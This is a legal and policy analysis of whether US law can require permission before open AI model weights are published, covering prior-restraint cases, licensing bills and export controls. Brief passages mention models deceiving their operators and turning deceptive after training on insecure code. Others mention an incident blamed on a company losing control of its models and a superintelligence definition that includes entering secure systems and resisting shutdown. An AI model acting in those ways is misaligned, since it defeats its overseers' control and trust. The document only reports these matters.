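A court could also avoid deciding whether weights are speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a law that would shut down the video app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and unanimously upheld the law on national security grounds. If a court reviewed a narrow ban on publishing weights the same way, the outcome would depend on the government's evidence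 of danger.

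## Can the government require permission before publication?

The government can require a permit for speech if clear rules bind the official who issues it, the decision comes quickly, and a judge can review it. It can almost never get a court order against publishing particular information, even when it cites national security. Congress could therefore probably write a constitutional licensing law for the most dangerous open weights, but it would have much more trouble making researchers get permission to publish papers. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that the Court's rulings have left a narrow path for federal regulation of open weights.

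### Why courts distrust orders made in advance

In the 1920s, a Minnesota law let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. Jay Near published the *Saturday Press*, an antisemitic Minneapolis weekly that accused city officials of protecting gangsters, and a judge ordered him to stop. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4 in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Chief Justice Hughes wrote that officials could sue for libel after publication, but the state could not suppress the paper in advance. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a wartime ban on publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

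Troopship sailing dates are an unusually easy case for blocking publication. An enemy who reads the date can attack within days, and the deaths can't be undone. In later cases, the government has tried to show that other secrets are just as dangerous.

The government failed to block publication in the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The *Times* had begun publishing a leaked, classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop it. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint, and all nine justices wrote separately.

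The best-known standard comes from Justice Potter Stewart. He believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the national interest, but he could not say that it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Only Justice White joined Stewart's opinion, although the majority needed both their votes. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a paper on the legal risks of AI regulation, incorrectly attributes the standard to the whole Court.

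Releasing open weights easily meets the "irreparable" part of Stewart's standard, because nobody can recall them. The other parts are much harder to prove, because a released model causes a disaster only if somebody decides to misuse it and succeeds, which may take months or never happen. Stewart and White also stressed that Congress had not authorised courts to stop this kind of publication. An AI statute could remove that objection, but it could not lower the constitutional standard.

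Whether a restraint comes from a licensing law or a court order also affects what a publisher can safely do. On Good Friday 1963, civil rights leaders marched in Birmingham, Alabama, without a city permit and against a judge's order. In *Walker v. Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld their convictions for disobeying the order because they should have challenged it in court first. Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham*, it overturned one leader's conviction for marching without a permit because the permit law gave officials almost unlimited discretion. A developer could similarly publish without a required licence and challenge the licensing law at trial, at the risk of prison if the challenge failed. But a developer who disobeyed a judge's order not to publish might be convicted even if the order was unconstitutional.

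A law that only punishes people after publication is generally not a prior restraint. Congress could ban the release of certain models and leave prosecutors to enforce the ban afterwards. The ban would still have to pass the ordinary First Amendment tests.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The federal government once persuaded a judge to stop a magazine from publishing technical information. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political monthly, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist. Morland had no access to classified documents. He had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and he wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons.

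The editors sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department said it contained restricted data and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, "restricted data" covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and some other nuclear information, unless the government has removed it from the category. Such information is often called "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. The government argued that the law applied even to ideas Morland had put together from public sources. The Act makes it a crime to disclose restricted data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It also allows the government to ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to do or not do something.

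Judge Robert Warren temporarily stopped publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb at home from the article, but he thought it might help a country with enough resources to build one sooner. He considered the Pentagon Papers different because they contained history and Congress had not authorised an injunction against publishing them. He concluded that the government had met Stewart's standard.

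Warren also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the magazine's freedom of speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war that killed everyone and ended that freedom too.

Under Warren's reasoning, the size of a possible disaster can make up for its low probability, which is hard to reconcile with Stewart's demand for near certainty. A court that followed it could block publication of any model with a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

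No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning. While the appeal was pending, a researcher found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the government's Los Alamos library, where officials had placed it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, then described the bomb's design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. Madison's *Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September, three days after the Seventh Circuit heard the appeal. The government dropped the case the next day because the information was now public, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

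Warren's decision is therefore weak support for an order against publishing AI research. A preliminary ruling by one trial judge does not bind other judges, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when applied to private citizens. But the rule is still in the Atomic Energy Act, and a capability report that included a nuclear weapon design could fall under it.

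Hansen's letter also shows why an order against one publisher may not keep a secret. *The Progressive* could not print its article, but other people could work out much of the same information. An order against publishing a method for drawing dangerous abilities out of a widely available model could fail for the same reason, because another researcher may discover the method independently. Weights are harder to reproduce, since a rival has to train a comparable model. An order issued before any copy leaves the developer would therefore be more effective against weights than against a research method, although the method has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection.

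### From film boards to park permits

Courts are more tolerant of licensing systems with good procedures. Maryland once required cinemas to submit films to a state board before showing them. Ronald Freedman, who managed a Baltimore cinema, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state convicted him, though it conceded that the board would have approved the film.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the procedure could suppress lawful films. If the board refused a licence, the cinema had to start a court case, and the law did not guarantee a quick decision. The Court required a film licensing system to work in the following way:

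1. Within a short, fixed period, the board must either license the film or go to court to stop it.
2. Until a judge rules, the board may delay the film only briefly, to preserve the existing situation.
3. The judge must decide promptly, and the board must prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect the film.

Under these rules, the board can't ban a film just by failing to answer. The law must also give officials definite standards, as the Court explained in *Shuttlesworth*. Otherwise an official could reject an application because of its politics and give another reason.

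The Court has since relaxed these requirements for some licences. *City of Littleton v. Z. J. Gifts* (2004) concerned a licence for an adult bookshop. The Court accepted ordinary court procedures because the city used neutral criteria and did not judge individual books. The city did not have to start the lawsuit.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court went further and unanimously held that permit rules unrelated to content do not have to follow *Freedman*. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people, and activists challenged the rule after officials refused them permits for some of their rallies to legalise marijuana. The rule applied to picnics and football matches as well as rallies. Officials could refuse a permit for reasons such as a double booking or the applicant's unpaid bill for earlier damage, but not because of what the speakers planned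 to say.

The Court required even content-neutral rules like Chicago's to have standards clear enough to guide officials and allow effective review by a judge, so Mark and Scher overstate it when they write that such rules need no procedural safeguards. Chicago's officials also had to decide within 14 days, or 28 if they extended the deadline, and explain any refusal.

### A licence for publishing weights

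Congress can require a licence without following *Freedman* or *Thomas* if weights are not speech, although the licensing agency must still follow ordinary administrative law. If weights are speech, the required procedure depends on how officials decide which models are too dangerous.

Suppose a law required every developer above a certain size to store weights securely and complete a safety test before release. An official who only checked that the developer had done this would be acting much like Chicago's park officials. But if the official could refuse a licence because the model gave good answers about making pathogens, the official's role would look more like that of Maryland's film board, since the decision would depend on what the model could tell people.

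Mark and Scher think a court could rule either way on a licensing requirement. They argue that safety tests target what a model does, such as deceiving its operators, rather than the opinions it expresses. They contrast this with DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that avoids questions about the Tiananmen Square protests. But they accept that many tests consist of reading the text a model produces, so a court might treat a mandatory test as a content-based restriction.

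Mark and Scher also discuss the objection that training a model to pass a government test could change what it says about other subjects, including politics. A similar side effect appeared in one experiment, where a model trained to write insecure computer code became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. Mark and Scher expect that better understanding of models will reduce this problem, but a developer could use it now to argue that the test affects lawful speech.

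A weights licence also differs from a park permit because a developer who can't get one may not be able to publish the weights at all, whereas a group that can't use one park can hold its rally elsewhere or on another day. Selling access through a website would give users many of the model's answers, but researchers still couldn't study the weights. This difference makes *Thomas* a risky precedent, so Congress would be safer following *Freedman* even if it thinks the licence is content-neutral.

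A licensing law could give an agency 30 days to approve a release or ask a judge to stop it. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could publish. If the agency went to court, a judge could keep the weights offline during a short hearing, where the government would have to prove the danger. The judge might hear evidence in private, because test results can contain dangerous information. The government would need access to the model before the deadline, since the developer knows more about it and controls the evidence.

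A brief delay is easier to justify for model weights than for newspapers. A model released a month late is usually still useful, but news about an election may be worthless after the vote. A mistaken release of weights also can't be undone. These reasons support a pause while experts test a model, but not giving an agency the power to delay release for years.

Definite standards may be the hardest safeguard to provide. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI policy in several jurisdictions, finds no commonly adopted standards for deciding when developers should openly release advanced models. It proposes tying the degree of openness to a rigorous risk assessment. Mark and Scher suggest basing the rules on the risk categories that OpenAI and Anthropic already use. Such rules would be more precise than a general ban on "unsafe" models, but both companies sell access to closed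 models and have a commercial interest in how the law treats open competitors.

Mark and Scher also rely on *Holder* to argue that the government can restrict releases to prevent harms that it can't prove are imminent. The comparison is weaker than they suggest because *Holder* concerned a criminal law, not a licensing system, and the government did not seek an order to stop the challengers' lessons. The decision may help show that preventing terrorism is a compelling interest, but it does not lower the standard for a prior restraint.

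Congress would also have to create the permission system. Mark and Scher think courts would reject an agency's claim that an old, general statute gives it this power, because courts require clear authority from Congress for decisions of great national importance. They add that a new law should specify when a developer becomes entitled to release a model, because the government must offer a fair procedure before taking that entitlement away. Their publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says on its page for *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the subject is outside its team's expertise and calls the analysis a starting point. The paper is a useful outline of the doctrine but not strong evidence of how judges would rule.

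Vagle argues that export control is the government's only realistic tool for restricting a release today, and that it places few checks on officials, according to a summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*. If the government used it and lost a First Amendment case, it could lose its power over releases in the near term, and Congress might give up on a better law. If it won, officials could restrict models with little supervision. Vagle therefore advises building free-speech protections into any licence.

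His advice is sensible even if the First Amendment does not apply, because deadlines, written reasons and a quick hearing would protect developers from arbitrary decisions. These safeguards would make the system slower and more expensive to run. The government would also sometimes lose, but its case for blocking publication is weak if it cannot explain to a judge why a model is dangerous.

### Classifying AI research

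Classifying research would be much harder. Mark and Scher consider giving agencies the power to classify sensitive AI discoveries, much as the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear information. Researchers could publish some findings only after the government declassified them. The aim would be to keep hostile governments and criminals from learning how to build dangerous systems.

Requiring permission before publication would be a content-based restriction on academic papers, which are clearly speech. A computer science paper is not advertising just because a company employs its author, though Mark and Scher suggest that courts might protect commercial research less. They conclude that an order enforcing the requirement would face Justice Stewart's standard from the Pentagon Papers case, which the government could meet only with hard evidence of danger.

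According to a 2025 paper, nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential the way the government had demonstrated the atomic bomb's. The government would now have more evidence, such as the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* attributes to OpenAI losing control of its models. But that incident does not show that publishing a particular research paper would surely and immediately cause irreparable harm.

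The nuclear comparison also fails because most AI research has ordinary uses. A more efficient training method might help someone build a dangerous model, or might equally improve a translation service. A born-secret rule for such ideas would apply to thousands of people in universities and companies who have never worked with classified information. It would also be hard to follow, since researchers often can't predict which improvements will produce dangerous abilities.

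The government has more power over people who agree to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had published a book about the Vietnam War without the review his contract required. The Supreme Court made him give up his profits, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. An agency could impose similar terms on staff and contractors who test models with government secrets, but it could not use *Snepp* to control an independent researcher who never signed such an agreement.

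### Pressure without a licensing law

The federal government does not officially require a licence to release AI models. President Trump's June 2026 executive order rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or publishing models, as quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). An executive order does not limit Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Reason objects that rejecting such requirements means little if officials can restrict a model as soon as it is available.

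Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to cut off foreign users of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Access to Fable 5 returned after 19 days, on terms the company and the government had negotiated privately. Even if export law allows this, the process was nearly the opposite of what *Freedman* requires, because the government published no standard for its decision and no judge considered the danger before the models went offline.

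Voluntary reviews can also become compulsory in practice, because companies may agree to them out of fear of what will happen if they refuse. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models a "de facto" licensing system. The Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, the vice chair of a White House AI task force, expects the government to again use export controls against a company that does not "cooperate".

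The Supreme Court has treated informal government pressure as censorship. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but distributors stopped selling the listed titles. The Court held that this informal system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An AI company would have a similar argument if officials used threats to stop it from publishing, but it would have to show that they had gone beyond persuasion and that the First Amendment covered what it wanted to publish.

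Open-weight developers need this argument less for now, since the framework reportedly excludes their models. Tech Policy Press attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. Because the framework is unpublished, developers can't easily check how far the exclusion extends or what might end it.

### What legislators have written

The main American bills and statutes differ most in whether they let anyone stop a release before it happens. The table includes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, because it would create an emergency power to do so.

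| Text | Status in December 2026 | Limit on distributing weights | Who decides, and by what standard | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in 2024 | Ban on releasing covered models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer first; the attorney general could then sue | State court |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None; developers must publish safety information | The developer, under its own safety framework | State court, if the attorney general seeks penalties |
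| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None in the final version; similar disclosure duties | The developer, under its own safety framework | State court, if the attorney general seeks penalties |
| Senate draft | Not law; no text public when the press reported it in September | Power to block certain advanced models | The government, if it judges a model unsafe | Challenge in federal court |
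| FRONTIER Act | Not law; introduced in June 2026 | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict deployment | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Ordinary court review, unless the law excludes it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not law; introduced in September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence; licence for other advanced models | A new federal department, based on capabilities and technical thresholds | Ordinary court review, unless the law excludes it |

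SB 1047 would have let developers decide for themselves whether a release was too risky, without requiring a licence, but they could have been sued if they were wrong. It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the "critical harms" it covered included mass casualties and at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks. If a judge had blocked a release at the attorney general's request, the order would have raised the same prior-restraint questions as the order against *The Progressive*.

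SB 53 replaced that approach with disclosure. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model by the time they release it. These duties also apply when a company releases weights. The state does not approve the framework, but a company can face a penalty if it releases a model above a risk level it promised not to exceed. The company can change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

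New York's legislature originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's SB 53. Neither state requires permission to publish weights.

The First Amendment still applies to disclosure laws because they make companies speak. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the outcome of a challenge may depend on which level of scrutiny a court chooses. Courts generally accept requirements to publish plain facts about a product more readily than requirements to discuss a disputed subject. A report on which tests a developer ran looks like plain fact, but a company might argue that predictions of catastrophe are a disputed subject. SB 53 allows companies to remove details that would threaten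 public safety, so it can require a summary finding without forcing them to reveal a dangerous method.

The Senate draft goes much further and would let the government block certain releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the draft. It would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and there was a dispute over who should run the tests. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could include SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

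Its provision for federal court review helps but is incomplete. It leaves the company to challenge a decision to block its model, whereas *Freedman* requires the censor to go to court. That difference might be acceptable under *Littleton* if the criteria were neutral. If officials judged the model's answers, it would be safer to require the government to start the case and prove the danger.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has a narrower standard. According to Crowell & Moring, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model whose development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". "Imminent" is closer to Stewart's standard than "unsafe" is, but the Secretary would make the finding, and a judge would review it only if the developer sued.

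The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to a full licensing system. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new agency was in place. Companies would then need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models and approval to deploy them, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. Company decision-makers and some unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. That might include someone who reposted prohibited weights but had not helped train them.

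The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secure systems without permission, and keep operating when someone tries to shut the system down. A court could treat these abilities as conduct rather than speech, which would help the government. But a permanent ban on distributing a model, regardless of its developer's precautions, would be much harder to justify under the First Amendment than a temporary hold for testing.

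Other proposals could restrict open weights or capability details without requiring a licence. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to be able to shut down their systems, which a developer cannot do once strangers hold copies. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Crowell & Moring describe both as part of the agenda for the next Congress. A court might compare Warner's ban with the ban on DVD-unlocking programs in *Corley*, but banning papers that describe such methods in ordinary language would restrict speech more seriously.

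AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects that earlier bipartisan proposals would have granted licenses for open release only to low-risk frontier models and made some downloads a crime. Congress has not passed any of these restrictions. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

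The European Union's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get a licence before release, but the European Commission can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

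## Do export controls reach weights that anyone can download?

US export controls generally do not cover weights that anyone can download and pass on. The main system, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), excludes most published technology and software. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the EAR, put model weights on its control list for the first time in January 2025 but exempted published ones, and it removed the listing in November 2026. Because the exclusion is only a regulation, BIS could try to narrow it for weights, as it already has for encryption software and for files used to make guns.

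### How the regulations decide what they cover

An exporter first has to work out whether an item is "subject to the EAR". According to the law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, this covers American items, anything exported from the United States, foreign products with more than a minimal amount of American content, and some foreign products made with American technology or equipment. An item can be a physical object, software, or technology, meaning information needed to develop, make or use something.

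The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry and the destination together determine whether the export needs a licence. Items without an entry are classified as EAR99 and usually need no licence, unless they are going to an embargoed country, a restricted company or a weapons programme. Anyone who wilfully exports without a required licence can be jailed for up to 20 years.

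Published software is not subject to the US Export Administration Regulations, so its publisher does not have to determine its export control classification number (ECCN) or check who downloads it. Separate rules still restrict some services that Americans provide to foreign weapons programmes.

### What counts as published

The published exclusion in section 734.7 of the regulations applies to unclassified technology or software that someone has "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a national laboratory's guide for its staff, lists posting on a public website as an example. The exclusion also covers subscriptions that anyone can buy, so charging for a copy does not matter.

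A release therefore has to allow members of the public to get the file and to pass it on. Many releases that developers call open do not clearly meet both conditions.

| How the developer releases the weights | Probably published? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and redistribute them | Yes | Meets both conditions |
| Anyone can download them after entering a name and accepting terms that allow redistribution | Yes | The form does not exclude anybody |
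| Anyone can download them, but nobody may pass them on | No | Restricts further dissemination |
| The developer approves each applicant | No | The public cannot get them |
| Customers can use the model only through a website | No | Nobody receives the weights |

Licences that restrict use are harder to classify. Meta's licences for its Llama models let people redistribute the weights if they pass on the licence terms, but very large companies need separate permission to use them. These terms restrict use while still allowing recipients to share the model. Free software licences also attach conditions to redistribution, and exporters have long treated software under them as published. WilmerHale was more cautious, advising that the treatment of open-weight models would depend "on the terms of their license".

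It is unclear whether a model is available to "the public" if its licence excludes some people. Meta did not grant rights to some Llama 3.2 models to people living in the European Union, though anyone outside it could download them. BIS could argue that such a model is not available to the public, while Meta could answer that the exclusion from export controls does not require everyone on Earth to have permission. BIS does not appear to have ruled publicly on any model licence, but developers can ask it for advice under a procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018).

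Section 734.7 also does not specify who must make the file public. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, but somebody leaked the weights within about a week. A person who found the file on a public site could argue that it had been published. The leaker's argument would be much weaker, because the weights were still private when the leaker took them.

### Research intended for publication

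Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that result from fundamental research, as long as the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and which the researchers have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treat research intended for publication as fundamental "whether it is ever accepted by scientific journals or not".

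The fundamental research exclusion protects most academic work on capability details before it becomes public. A researcher can tell a foreign colleague about an unpublished method for testing a model if she is free to publish the results and intends to. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor briefly reviews the paper for trade secrets, but not if the sponsor can forbid publication. It covers only the results of the research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* makes clear that if a company gives a university secret weights for an experiment, those weights are not exempt just because the experiment is fundamental research.

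The rule can restrict researchers who withhold dangerous details more than those who publish them. Suppose a laboratory discovers how to draw a dangerous biological skill out of a model, and publishes the test score but decides to keep the method private. The method then loses the exclusion and may become subject to the EAR, so sending it to a trusted biosecurity expert abroad could require a licence, although posting it publicly would not. Similarly, an unrestricted release of weights is exempt, but a release to 50 vetted foreign researchers may not be.

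Export law therefore already draws a line similar to the proposed one between independent publication and coordinated assistance. It does so for reasons that have little to do with danger, since unrestricted publication gives the weights to everyone, not only to vetted researchers.

### Is the first upload an export?

Section 734.7 excludes software that someone has already made available to the public. If weights are private until they reach a public server, BIS could argue that the first upload exports unpublished software. On that reading, the exclusion would cover everyone who reposted the file but not the original developer.

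An older official answer contradicts that reading. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), a scientist asks whether he needs a licence to send a paper on controlled technology to a foreign publisher. BIS answered that he did not, because the regulations did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from COGR, an association of research universities, quotes a matching provision excluding technology and software that "are already published or will be published".

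In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* removed the words "will be published" from that provision and put the protection for manuscripts in a separate paragraph. The new paragraph covers algorithms and data sets as well as papers, but only when someone submits them to co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organisers or certain researchers in the hope of publication. Posting weights on a developer's own website is not such a submission.

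The better reading is still that a genuine public release is exempt from the start. BIS presented the 2016 changes as clarification and gave no sign that it wanted to require a license for every first posting of controlled information. For encryption software, BIS also specially defines "export" to include making the software available online to people abroad without adequate precautions. It would hardly have needed that definition if every public upload were already an export. But the text is less clear than it was in 2001, and no court appears to have decided the question for weights.

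Transfers before the release date are riskier. Developers often send new models to cloud companies a few days early so that customers can use them on launch day. A company abroad then receives weights that the public can't yet obtain, and the paragraph on manuscripts does not obviously apply. A later public release might not excuse the earlier transfer.

### The short life of ECCN 4E091

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, a technology classification for the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS explained that weights needed control because thieves could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It gave the example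 of a model trained on chemical or biological data that helped non-experts design weapons and fix their mistakes.

The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Doing that many would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips more than nine months, at 400 trillion useful calculations a second each. WilmerHale reported that BIS knew of no model that met the criteria yet but expected some soon. Exports to any country needed a licence, though companies from 17 friendly countries and Taiwan could often use an exception.

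The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained on certain chips subject to the EAR. A developer that trained a model on those chips in Singapore could therefore need a US licence to send the weights to Brazil.

BIS exempted every published model. It described this as "consistent with its general practice" and cited a 2024 Commerce Department report, which recommended monitoring open weights but not restricting them yet. BIS's argument about theft applies at least as strongly to open weights, since anyone can download them. BIS chose not to control open weights in 2025, but the exemption is not a finding that they were safe.

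Publishing a larger model could also raise the threshold for closed ones, because a closed model's weights were exempt if it had used no more training calculations than the largest published model. If the largest published model had used 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt despite exceeding the original threshold, but one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ would still need a licence.

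BIS also exempted closed models that a company made by training a published model further, if the extra training stayed under 10²⁵ calculations or 10% of the original training, whichever was larger. For the published model in this example, the limit was 3 × 10²⁵ calculations.

The floating threshold made sense because controlling a closed model does little good if rivals can download something comparable. But it compared models only by the number of calculations used to train them, so an inefficiently trained published model could have exempted a much more capable closed model from controls. As WilmerHale described it, the threshold did not depend on where the published model came from, so a Chinese laboratory could have raised it for American companies by releasing a model trained with more calculations.

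BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that Commerce had already rescinded the rule, but the text was still in the regulations. An alert that month from Kirkland & Ellis (2025) was headed "Rule Currently in Effect".

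This confusion lasted 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, noting that BIS had never enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed both ECCN 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad. BIS kept some of the Diffusion Rule's provisions on chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

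As of early December 2026, the Commerce Control List appears to have no entry for model weights. Private weights remain subject to the EAR, usually as EAR99 items, and BIS can require a licence for particular transactions, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. A specialised model might also fall under an entry for something else, such as technology for making missile parts. If its developer published it, the exclusion for published technology would ordinarily apply to it too.

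### The encryption exception

In 1996, the Commerce Department took over export controls on most encryption software from the State Department. President Clinton ordered it to keep controlling such software even after publication because of what the software could do, regardless of any information it conveyed. BIS therefore did not apply its exclusion for published material to encryption software, though it still allowed people to export the same source code in a printed book.

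The exception became less strict as encryption spread through ordinary commerce. From 2000, people could post encryption source code without waiting for permission if they notified the government of the web address or supplied a copy. In 2021, BIS dropped this requirement for most public source code but kept it for non-standard cryptography, meaning encryption methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published.

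Congress or BIS could use the later encryption rules as a model for a light rule on open weights. Developers above some threshold would tell the government about a release and provide a copy, but would not have to wait for approval. Officials could then test the model while it was in public use. They could not reverse the release if they found a serious danger, but the rule would burden speech much less than a licence requirement.

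### The arms regulations and approval before publication

The State Department runs a separate system for weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover "technical data" about items on the US Munitions List. A general-purpose language model would not normally be on that list, but a model built to guide a missile could be.

The ITAR exclude information in the "public domain", including material in bookshops, libraries and published patents. In its proposal for the 2016 changes, the Bureau of Industry and Security described this exclusion and its own exclusion for published information as long-standing positions of the State and Commerce Departments. But the ITAR definition also includes public release "after approval" by the relevant government agency. The State Department has sometimes taken this to mean that people need permission to put technical data into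 the public domain.

An older version of the ITAR required anyone publishing technical data to obtain government approval first. In 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that using the rules to stop private researchers from publishing ideas about cryptography would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. The State Department removed that requirement in 1984. In 2015, it proposed to state expressly that releasing technical data to the public required authorisation. Researchers and gun owners objected, and the department left that wording out of its 2016 rule but did not give up its position that authorisation was required.

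### Defense Distributed against the federal government

The State Department had already applied that position to Defense Distributed, the company that later fought New Jersey over its gun files. In May 2013, the company posted files for the Liberator, its printable pistol, and people reportedly downloaded them more than 100,000 times within days. The department told the company to take the files down until officials decided whether they were technical data. The company complied and asked for a decision. The department answered almost two years later, and only after the company sued in May 2015. It said that the ITAR covered some of the files.

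A federal trial judge in Texas refused to let the company repost the files while the case continued. He assumed that the files were speech but thought that the rules would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit upheld his refusal 2–1 without deciding the First Amendment question. It reasoned that wrongly keeping the files offline would restrict some of the company's speech only until the case ended, whereas foreigners could download files wrongly allowed online and keep them even if the government later won.

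The same argument would help the government in a dispute over a new open-weight model, because that release can't be reversed either. But the argument would also let an agency suppress lawful speech for years just by claiming that the harm would be permanent. Judge Edith Jones dissented for similar reasons. She thought the State Department was imposing a prior restraint on Americans who wanted to share information with each other, and that the majority should have considered whether that restraint was legal.

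The Trump administration settled the case in 2018, agreeing to let the company publish and to pay nearly $40,000 towards the company's legal costs. Washington State and other states sued, and on 31 July, one day before the planned release, Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the government from allowing publication. In November 2019, he ruled that the State Department had acted unlawfully by failing to notify Congress and to explain why it had reversed its position.

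In January 2020, the government announced that it would move most civilian firearms and the related technology from the State Department's list to Commerce's. Any gun file on a public website would then have counted as "published" and escaped Commerce's controls, so BIS added a second exception to keep gun files controlled. Another federal judge in Seattle, Richard Jones, blocked the transfer of gun files anyway. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit reversed him 2–1 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing this kind of decision under ordinary administrative law. The litigation ended without an appeals court deciding whether the federal government can require a licence to post a gun file.

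### The firearm exception as a template

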